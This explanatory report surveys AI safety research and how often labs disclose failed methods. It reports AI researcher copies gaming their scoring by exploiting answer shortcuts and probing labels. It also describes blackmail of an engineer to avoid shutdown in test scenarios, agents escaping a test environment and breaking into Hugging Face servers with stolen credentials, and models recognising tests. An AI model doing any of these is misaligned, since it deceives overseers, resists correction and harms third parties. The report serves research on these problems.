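In April 2026 Anthropic tested whether AI could do safety research by itself, using the problem of weak-to-strong supervision. The problem suited automation because every idea could be given a single score, called performance gap recovered (PGR). Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, with an open model of half a billion parameters as the teacher and a model of four billion as the student. The best PGR they achieved was 0.23.

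Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days, running their own experiments and sharing results on a forum. They reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). If the teacher scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, that would be an improvement from 64.6% to 79.4%. Giving each copy a different, vague starting point helped a lot. Without one, they soon settled on similar ideas, but still did almost three times as well as the people.

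The copies also cheated. On a maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Another ran the program on a coding task where the model was supposed to judge whether the program was correct. Anthropic disqualified these entries.

The copies could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account, that this essentially turned their test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. In an extreme case, a copy trained many models from different random starting points, kept the one that happened to score best and used it to train the next generation. Copies also found correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. The team had not predicted these tricks, and when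 it blocked some, the copies found others. A score of 0.97 after unlimited attempts is therefore weaker evidence than the same score on a first attempt would be.

The team then tried two of the methods on new maths and coding datasets, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still about double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse at coding. This method relied heavily on the student's judgement before training, which was much poorer for code than for maths.

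Anthropic also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system. The best version improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement describes the method as the most effective one, but its technical post identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the original dataset, well below the top methods. If the technical post is right, the result is little evidence of how the best method would have done.

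The method described in the technical post treats each of the teacher's labels as evidence that may be wrong. It estimates how reliable the teacher is on examples of that kind and combines this with what the large model already thinks. Suppose the teacher prefers answer A and is right 60% of the time on similar examples, while the large model gives A only a 30% chance of being better. The probability that A is better is then

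(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.39

so the method now favours B, and the student trains on the corrected label. If the large model had no opinion and gave A a 50% chance, the same calculation would give 0.6, and the teacher's label would stand. Something like this happened with Sonnet 4, whose base model had preferences too weak to correct many labels.

The team suspected that it had not elicited those preferences well enough, because it had asked the model for a single letter, A or B, with no chance to reason first. That is a fair reason not to dismiss the method after one trial, but the team also concluded more broadly that the copies tended to find ideas that exploited peculiarities of the models and data they were working with. The post covers the failed transfer in one paragraph, while its opening summary describes automating this kind of research as "already practical".

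### A production model in August 2026

Four months later, Anthropic reported success on a production-grade model, but on a different problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI systems as researchers to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, mostly in small open models. In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, saved before most of its safety training.

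Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap between the checkpoint's score and a perfect score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72%.

In April, the AI researchers developed their methods on a small model, and Anthropic then applied one to a large model. In August, Sonnet 5 tested every idea directly on the Opus checkpoint, so no method had to transfer between models. It could change only the training data, not the training method. The score came from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, rather than PGR. The researchers rejected any solution that significantly worsened one of the ten problems, made the model more suspicious of tests or made it refuse more harmless requests.

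The August experiment also had no weak teacher supplying flawed labels. Sonnet 5 was slightly less capable than the Opus checkpoint, scoring 156 against 158 on an index that combines many benchmarks, but its job was to find training data that improved an audit score. Success at that does not show that a strong model can learn the right answers from a supervisor who is often wrong, so it does not address the April failure.

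Luck probably also accounts for some of the 65%, because it is the best result of many attempts and comes from the same audits the researchers used to choose the winner. Chen and colleagues make this point about their experiments on small models, where they tried about 150 methods per problem. In its summary for general readers, Anthropic calls the winning dataset roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production safety training. But production training must address far more than ten problems, and Anthropic gives political bias as an example of something the experiment did not measure. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

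The experiments on small models suggest that the April methods transferred poorly partly because the AI researchers had developed their ideas on one dataset. In August the AI researchers had to improve three to five benchmarks at once for each problem, and the overall score was a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. For all ten problems, the leading methods then beat the untrained model on a benchmark the AI researchers had not seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the team optimised against only one benchmark, the results did not generalise.

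### Looking for truth without labels

If human labels are unreliable, another option is to train without them. A model that has read much of the internet may already represent which statements are true, in which case researchers only have to find that representation. Collin Burns, later the lead author of OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper, and three colleagues had proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) to find it.

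CCS turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A linear probe reads the model's activations on each text and gives a probability that it is true, p⁺ for the first and p⁻ for the second. Training adjusts the probe to make this quantity small:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term penalises hedging. For example, a probe that answers 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, while one that answers 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25. The formula uses no labels, and the hope was that little inside a model besides knowledge would be so consistent.

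*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, December 2023) showed that contrast-consistent search, a method meant to find what a model knows without labelled data, can give a perfect score to a probe that ignores whether answers are correct. For example, a probe could output 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" when a question has an even number of words, and the reverse when the number is odd. Its loss would be exactly zero, the best possible. The paper proved that the same construction works for any yes-or-no property of the questions.

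The proof shows that useless probes can score perfectly, but not that training will find them. The researchers tested whether it does, using film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. CCS and two other methods that don't use labels could normally tell positive reviews from negative ones. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, all three methods fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews, no better than guessing. The other two methods sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and so did CCS in many runs, depending on its random starting point.

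Real data would rarely contain anything so obvious, so the next test added a random opinion from a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert that everyone copies. The methods learned to predict Alice's opinion and ignored the review. A model trained to follow instructions showed an equally clear effect only when Alice expressed her opinion repeatedly and emphatically. The researchers also admitted that the probes might have been tracking only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than her beliefs.

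Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to have the same problem as CCS. A better method might ignore an irrelevant word such as "banana", but representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. Those beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge, so a consistency check would not distinguish them. Google DeepMind was criticising a method developed elsewhere, not abandoning its own, but its work set a test for later methods.

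### A success and its limits

In June 2025 Anthropic reported much better results in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues. The paper introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which has a model label a whole dataset and then trains the model on those labels. ICM searches for labels that fit together, scoring a set by how well the model can predict each label from all the others, minus a penalty for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same maths problem as correct. Without that penalty, the model could get a good score by marking everything true.

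The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight, and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps any change that improves the score and occasionally accepts one that does not, especially early on, so that it can recover from a few bad initial labels.

On tests of maths and common misconceptions, models trained with ICM matched models trained on the correct labels. They beat models trained on labels from paid workers at judging which of two chatbot answers was more helpful and harmless. The researchers thought these results looked too good to be true, so they copied a dataset into a new file without the labels and ran ICM again. One of them also reproduced the findings with different code and another model.

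The paper also includes a test that ICM was bound to fail. The researchers decided that any poem mentioning the sun was better than one that did not, but asked the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem does not involve the sun. The example is artificial, but it shows that ICM can find only concepts that are already salient to the model. This is a serious limit, because people may want a model to follow rules based on other concepts.

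The claim about chatbots also became weaker. In the original announcement, an assistant built from Claude 3.5 Haiku without human labels outperformed one trained with human labels. In the revised paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* by Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), an assistant built from Claude 4 Sonnet matched its human-supervised counterpart on average, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding.

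In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, including Fabien Roger, one of ICM's developers at Anthropic, reported in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that much simpler methods came close to ICM's results. On the helpfulness task, putting a single example with a random label in the prompt worked almost as well as using several correct ones. The example mostly showed the model what kind of answer to give. ICM's original prompts also ended with a stray space, which tends to make Llama models predict a number, so the untrained baseline probably scored lower than it should have.

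This affected the one test on which ICM was supposed to beat people, guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators got 60% right and ICM got 80%. The untrained model scored about 65% in the original study, but Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% from it, so most of the advantage over people was present before ICM was applied.

The group also had trouble reproducing ICM. On the helpfulness data, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46%, even though the original team had confirmed the settings. The group could have used correct labels to stop at the peak, but ICM is meant for cases where nobody has them. Training on more than ten times as much data improved results by about 10 percentage points with correct labels, while the simple methods gained less, gained nothing or collapsed. The group had not tested whether ICM would also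 fall behind.

### Three harder tests

In March 2026 many of the same researchers published *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a stress test of methods that use no labels, or use labels only from much easier tasks. They argued that the usual benchmarks were too easy because truth is the most prominent difference between examples, right and wrong answers are about equally common, and every question has an answer. Real tasks often lack all three features.

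Methods meant to detect truth can pick up a more prominent feature instead. The researchers gave models pairs of answers to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and had a character agree with one of them at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. In another test, the methods had to judge whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly all of them sorted the statements by political leaning instead, even though the prompt clearly asked about facts. Only one type of method, which combined many probes, avoided this, and it failed a similar test on offensive comments. These results extend Google DeepMind's objection from CCS to a wider range of methods and more natural distractions.

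Someone looking for sabotage will usually have many harmless examples and very few harmful ones. Researchers trained methods on sequences of computer commands that were 99% or 100% safe, then tested whether they ranked malicious sequences as more suspicious. None of the methods that used this data scored above 0.75 AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained instead on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 with a large Llama model but 0.67 with a small one.

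On maths, CCS did worse when its training data contained only correct solutions, as the researchers expected, but did as well as usual or better when the data contained only wrong ones. They had no good explanation for the second result, because in theory both datasets should lack the information the method needs.

A good method should be unsure about questions nobody can settle. To test this, the researchers mixed maths solutions with statements of political values and measured how much of the variation in each method's scores came from the maths. A method that was confident about maths and neutral about politics would get close to 100%, and one that was equally confident about both would get around 50%. Every method without full labels scored below 60%, including some that were good at the maths. The shorter account, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*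 (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), reports that one method came to mark all the politically liberal answers as correct.

As remedies, the researchers also tried combining many probes and mixing training on easy labelled questions with training on hard unlabelled ones. Both helped in some cases, but no technique did reliably well on all three challenges.

Instead of ICM, the study tested a method that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy. It left out weak-to-strong training and methods that retrain the whole model. Some of the data was unrealistic, particularly the mixture of maths and politics, which some methods could separate by topic alone. ICM might therefore do better than the methods in the study, though its failure with the sun poems suggests that it would do poorly on the first challenge.

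Canavan and colleagues worried most about failures that nobody would notice. If a company used one of these methods to catch an AI breaking the law in ways that people could not recognise, it would have no correct labels to check the results against. A reader of the January post had a related concern, that researchers would patch each problem just well enough to pass the latest benchmark. A team member replied that a method that solved 90% of the problem, including on new tests that other people had built, would still be useful where a 90% solution helps.

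### Refusals and reasons

Anthropic had difficulty training Claude not to blackmail people, even though it had labels and knew exactly what behaviour it wanted. In fictional tests of what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, a model working on its own has a goal and a chance to reach it by harmful means. In one well-known scenario, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair.

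In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model turned down the harmful option in situations similar to those in the tests. Its average misbehaviour rate on tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the preference model from Anthropic's ordinary training worked even less well.

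The researchers then generated new transcripts with instructions that encouraged the model to think about honesty, rules and human oversight, and removed those instructions before training. The model still turned down the harmful option in every transcript, but it explained its ethical reasons more often.

| Training data | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Refusals only, 30 million tokens | 15% |
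| Refusals with ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice without the final rewrite | 19% |

The advice data worked best for its size. In these conversations a user, not the AI, faces the dilemma, and Claude helps them think it through. Claude then rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the values and character it wants Claude to have. Leaving out this last step made the data almost useless. (The post's introduction gives the best result as zero, but its detailed comparison of the rewrite implies about 1%.)

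Kutasov and colleagues suggest that examples of good behaviour are often not enough, and that a model also has to learn why the behaviour is good. The experiments fit this explanation but do not separate the effect of the reasons from other changes, since rewriting an answer can also change its tone, detail and general quality. The amount of data does not seem to account for the difference, because the results were similar when each dataset had exactly 8,000 transcripts. The researchers acknowledge that they do not fully understand why several of their methods work.

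They have a separate explanation for the original misbehaviour. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. Placed in a dramatic story as an independent agent, the model may have fallen back on what it had read about AI, including a lot of science fiction. Sonnet 4 did misbehave more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced the misbehaviour, although nobody had written them for these tests. In another experiment, a larger set of such stories, combined with documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

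A low score on these tests could also be misleading. Training on situations very similar to the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests, but not in Anthropic's broader automated audits. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it. Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on this kind of data. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Its good test results in 2025 could therefore be due to training on very similar situations, or to its tendency to recognise tests.

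## What made the disclosures possible

As far as outsiders know, nothing forced Anthropic to disclose that it had trained two released models on situations very similar to its own tests. The same is true of most failures that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have disclosed. A few researchers have given their reasons, but the companies have explained almost none of these decisions, so any general account of why they disclosed these failures is inference.

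Six things may have made these disclosures possible. The researchers may have had an informal place to publish that had a lower bar than a paper. Perhaps no product or public promise depended on the method, or outsiders had already found the same thing. The team may have had another direction to move to, or senior members with reputations of their own. Or it may have chosen a measurable task in advance, which made failure hard to explain away. The table rates seven cases based on public evidence.

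| Case | Informal outlet | Little resting on the method | Outsiders found it first | Replacement at hand | Senior authors | Task chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, OpenAI, 2020 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Readable neurons, Anthropic, 2023 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Factual recall, Google DeepMind, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No |
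| Weak-to-strong training on chat preferences, OpenAI, 2023 | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Steering Gemini, Google DeepMind, 2025 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoders, Google DeepMind, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test awareness in Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic, 2025 | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |

Nearly all the conditions in the table were present for the decision on sparse autoencoders, which makes it a poor case for working out which one mattered. Anthropic made the disclosure about Sonnet 4.5 with almost none of them present. A bigger weakness is that the table lists only disclosures, and nobody outside the labs has a matching list of failures that teams kept quiet about. The table can therefore show that a condition was not necessary for disclosure, but not that any condition made disclosure more likely.

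### Places to publish small failures

In 2020, OpenAI's debate researchers used a public forum to describe a problem they hadn't solved. Most of the labs' own informal outlets came later. Anthropic's interpretability team began posting short updates on its Transformer Circuits site, and these became the model for both Google DeepMind's 2024 progress update and Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. OpenAI's alignment blog followed the same pattern.

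Google DeepMind's researchers asked readers not to treat the 2024 update as polished work on which they would stake their reputation. They tried to state how confident they were in each result, and expected to be wrong about some of them. This let them include failures too minor for a paper. For example, the team had wanted to test sparse autoencoders on Tracr models, which are small transformers compiled from a known program, so the right answer is available. Realistic tests required compressing those models, and the team came to think that this might be very difficult without changing the program being run. The team also reported trying several training suggestions from Anthropic's February update and adopting only one, so Anthropic could learn that another lab had decided against most of them.

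In March 2025 Smith and colleagues likewise thought other researchers might benefit from seeing their findings on sparse autoencoders in a less formal format than a paper. Writing a paper takes months, and a team that has just decided to work on something else probably has better uses for the time.

Labs could also disclose negative results in formal publications. OpenAI put its poor results on chat preferences in the main weak-to-strong paper, and the findings on Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests appeared in a system card. Informal outlets don't always draw attention to failures. Only Google DeepMind, in its 2024 update, explicitly promised negative results, and Anthropic's blog index lists the April 2026 work on automated weak-to-strong research without mentioning the method that failed to help Claude Sonnet 4.

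### Products, outsiders and alternatives

Researchers can give up a method more easily when nothing depends on it. Google DeepMind's work on how a model recalls athletes' sports fits this explanation well, since no product needed the answer. OpenAI's debate experiments fit too. The Gemini steering project fits less clearly, because a group inside Google had wanted to use the method but later came to prefer written instructions.

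Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest exception. Anthropic was selling the model, and its good behaviour in tests was part of the case that it was safe. OpenAI's weak-to-strong work also had a public goal behind it, since the company had announced a team in July 2023 that would try to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Five months later its researchers reported that their methods recovered little of the performance gap on the task closest to real safety training. They could present this as an early result on a hard problem, which is less embarrassing than failing at the end of the four years.

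Outside evidence influenced the decision on sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues cited three parallel projects with negative results, but only the steering study, from Stanford, was clearly independent of Google DeepMind's team. Arthur Conmy worked on both the unlearning study and the team's own experiment, and two of the team's researchers had worked on the probing study. The team had even less outside evidence when it gave up on steering Gemini. Ryan Greenblatt had made a sceptical prediction but had not run the experiment.

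Having an alternative also makes it easier to abandon a research direction. Google DeepMind already had linear probes for detecting harmful prompts, and its interpretability researchers named several other subjects they wanted to study. Anthropic could turn to sparse autoencoders when it gave up on training models with readable neurons.

Anthropic had no comparable replacement for reading a model's chain of thought, yet it reported the method's limits and kept using it. This suggests that having an alternative affects whether a team abandons a method more than whether it discloses the method's problems.

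### Reputations and scores

Wiblin introduced Nanda as one of the field's founding figures. Someone with that standing can call a popular method disappointing without readers suspecting that he could not make it work. Nanda also told Wiblin one reason for a safety team to be candid. He wanted decision-makers to trust the team when it said that an alarming demonstration was no cause for concern, so that they would also believe it when it said that something was. He was talking about models that resist shutdown, but the same reasoning applies to a team's claims about its own methods.

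Alex Turner had less to gain from announcing that steering Gemini had failed, since his earlier work had helped make steering vectors popular. In his announcement with Kurzeja, he explained that he wanted to improve scientific understanding of steering and for Greenblatt to get credit for the better prediction. A company could hardly require its researchers to have such personal motives, although it could stop them from acting on them.

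The standing of well-known researchers does little to explain why the labs disclosed failures, because such researchers also sign many of the labs' successful papers. Well-known researchers did work on the other projects, with Paul Christiano on debate, Chris Olah on Anthropic's readable neurons and Ilya Sutskever on weak-to-strong training. The Sonnet 4.5 disclosure does not fit the explanation, because Anthropic published it in the company's name and did not rely on any one researcher's standing.

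Choosing a task in advance mainly helps explain why a team recognised the failure. Smith and colleagues also thought their task would be useful if sparse autoencoders performed worse than other methods, because other researchers could use it to measure later improvements. The unlearning experiment had already been put to this use as part of SAEBench, a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders.

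Turner recounts noticing himself strain to explain away bad results. Such explanations are harder to sustain when prompting outscores steering on a test you picked yourself. Google DeepMind's work on factual recall had no such score, so the team had to judge for itself when it had tried enough explanations.

### Google DeepMind's publication rules

On 1 April 2025, within days of the announcement about sparse autoencoders, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. It had spoken to seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the report, which said that the new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and that researchers often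 had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. One current researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the papers on the transformer today.

Researchers also told the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Google DeepMind told the newspaper that it remained committed to research and that the changes preserved its teams' ability to publish.

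Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoder experiments used Gemma, a model anyone can download, and the method that performed best was a type of classifier that dates from 2016. A rival would learn little from them about building a better Gemini. A reviewer worried about competition would probably find a post about them easy to approve, but Google DeepMind has not explained how it reviews safety research or whether forum posts go through the same process as papers.

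The Gemini steering report is more surprising because it exposes a weakness in the first version of Gemini 1.5, although Google had already released a version without that weakness. The safety team has continued to publish limitations since April 2025, including the weakness of its deployed probes against adaptive attackers. These cases show that the rules don't block every unflattering result, but not how many they block.

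### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. OpenAI had brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, to investigate independently. Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

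OpenAI has not given specific reasons for firing the three safety researchers. It alleged a pattern of misconduct that broke its rules on handling information, but it did not connect the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that when the three accused the company of putting its own interests before safety, OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

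Korbak says OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the executive had given Wang access for recruiting, that she had asked for it to be removed, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed. All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to a news site.

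Nobody involved claims that OpenAI fired anyone for publishing a negative result. But two of the three worked on a limitation of a method OpenAI relies on. Korbak had helped find out why the chains of thought of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, and Balesni was trying to get companies to agree not to make the problem worse.

Korbak and colleagues argue that if behaviour that was normal one month can justify dismissal the next, employees have to guess what OpenAI permits. They asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Even if OpenAI is right that these three broke its rules, their colleagues could become more cautious because they do not know which actions it objected to. That caution would probably show first in informal conversations and forum comments, where much of the detail about failed methods has come from. There is no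 direct evidence yet that OpenAI's researchers disclose less than before.

### Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic gave outsiders unusually deep access in the autumn of 2026, then withheld much of what they had found most useful. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it might help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

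The first big result came on 5 November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding as progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Their agreement allowed METR to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

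Much less had been redacted from earlier reviews. In a review from March 2026, METR (2026) listed five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR broadly accepted the reasons, and thought that publishing the passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their entire review but had redacted nothing. However, they had worked only from the company's internal report. With deeper access, METR could reach its own conclusions about how fast Anthropic was moving, and it had more material that Anthropic did not want competitors to see.

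The company's reason for redacting could apply to failed research too, since a competitor that learns about a dead end can avoid it. That is a reason to publish failed safety work, but to keep failures secret when the work also makes models more capable. This suggests that labs will disclose failures more readily when a method is useful only for safety, though none has stated such a policy.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies publish too little about how well their safety efforts work, and that their claims are often too vague to check. Researchers at competing labs find it socially and legally difficult to share details privately, so they learn about each other's work mainly from public documents, which often leave out the practical details they need. Outside scientists have even less information.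 Cotra also wants evaluators to publish their evidence so that readers can judge the evaluators. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable, and notes that METR did not publish its prompts or code from the Hugging Face investigation.

### What outside reviewers can bring out

METR's reviews have made companies' safety arguments easier to question. METR was founded by Elizabeth Barnes, who had run OpenAI's debate trials. In October 2025, for its first review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) read redacted and unredacted drafts, followed up on the arguments and obtained further non-public evidence. Both the report and the review changed as a result.

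METR's May review (2026) came closest to exposing a failed method. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of its staff, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the survey had too few respondents and that its questions were too coarse, and that earlier research showed how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, and it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone.

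METR examined the survey because Anthropic's safety argument depended on it, and showed that the method was weak. If Anthropic had tried other ways of measuring the risk and dropped them, a review of the finished argument might not have mentioned them.

Reviewers can also reveal when what a company tells the public differs from what it believes. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's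 early warning threshold.

Other companies have taken part in less extensive reviews. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside the companies. The companies were helping METR assess their current systems and had not agreed to hand over a history of their research.

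### Laws and securities filings

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to the state within 15 days. The law protects some employees who report serious dangers. Companies may redact trade secrets but must describe the kind of information they removed and why.

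None of these duties covers a research method that did not work. The closest is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer might violate that ban by publicly citing a test it knew to be broken as evidence that its model was safe. But it could comply by dropping the test from its argument without disclosing that the test had failed.

Anthropic and other developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, and Reuters reported on 3 December that six of them had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year. The commitments are voluntary, and the reported terms cover audits and internal controls but not the disclosure of unsuccessful research.

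Securities law requires Anthropic to describe material risks to investors because the company has filed to sell shares to the public. In an amended filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. Five days earlier, METR had published a review that expressed doubts about the threshold. The timing suggests that the review may have had some influence, but Anthropic based its statement on what it expected from future models, while METR's review covered models that already existed in July.

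A failed safety method would belong in such a filing only if it mattered to investors, for example because a major product could not be released without it. Most of the methods that labs have publicly abandoned were far less important than that. Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, has had shareholders throughout, and there is no sign that it was ever required to tell them about sparse autoencoders.

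## How often labs disclose negative results

No one has established what share of failed safety research AI labs make public. Calculating it would require a list of the projects each lab started and how each one ended, which only the labs could compile.

The share of a lab's publications that report failures is easier to measure than the share of its failures that it publishes, but the first can mislead. Suppose a lab runs 100 projects, 60 of which fail, and publishes 30 of the successes and five of the failures. One in seven of its publications reports a failure, but it has disclosed only one in twelve of its failures. A second lab runs 100 projects, ten of which fail, and publishes all 100. One in ten of its publications reports a failure, so it looks less candid than the first lab even though it has disclosed every failure.

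Existing surveys were not designed to measure how often labs disclose negative results. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) collected 80 safety papers from AI companies and sorted them by subject. It left out unpublished research and research shared in forms other than papers, which it called a potentially significant limitation. The limitation is severe for negative results because labs have disclosed many of them in forum posts.

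*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often labs disclose negative results. Its small pilot study checked ten alignment papers for five signs of good practice, and only one paper met the standard for complete reporting. With so few papers, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 1.8% to 40.4%. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations in some substance. Admitting limitations in general terms therefore seems common, but it requires less disclosure than reporting failed experiments.

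Navaie also scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each of eight principles. Most came from leading labs, including OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI. All eight scored zero for full reporting. A top score required reporting failures alongside successes and stating in advance which outcomes mattered, but the principle also covered conflicts of interest and arrangements for correcting errors. Scorers had to choose the lower score when in doubt. The zeros therefore do not show that researchers hid failed experiments. Navaie chose the papers as illustrations, did most of the scoring himself, and describes the exercise as a test of the scoring scheme. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and two scorers, was under way in July 2026.

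### A count of Anthropic's blog

The index of Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog lists 56 entries from January 2025 to July 2026, each with a title and a short summary, which is enough for a rough count. Fifty remain after excluding six announcements, essays and lists of ideas: a call for fellowship applications, the introduction of a new team, a release of data from an earlier paper, a set of recommended research problems, and two pieces setting out a strategy and a theory.

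| What a reader learns from the title and summary | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A method worked, or a new tool is ready for use | 27 | Classifiers that withstood 3,000 hours of attempted jailbreaks |
| Models have a problem | 9 | Teams of AI agents are less aligned than single agents |
| A method fell short | 3 | Models' written reasoning often omits what influenced them |
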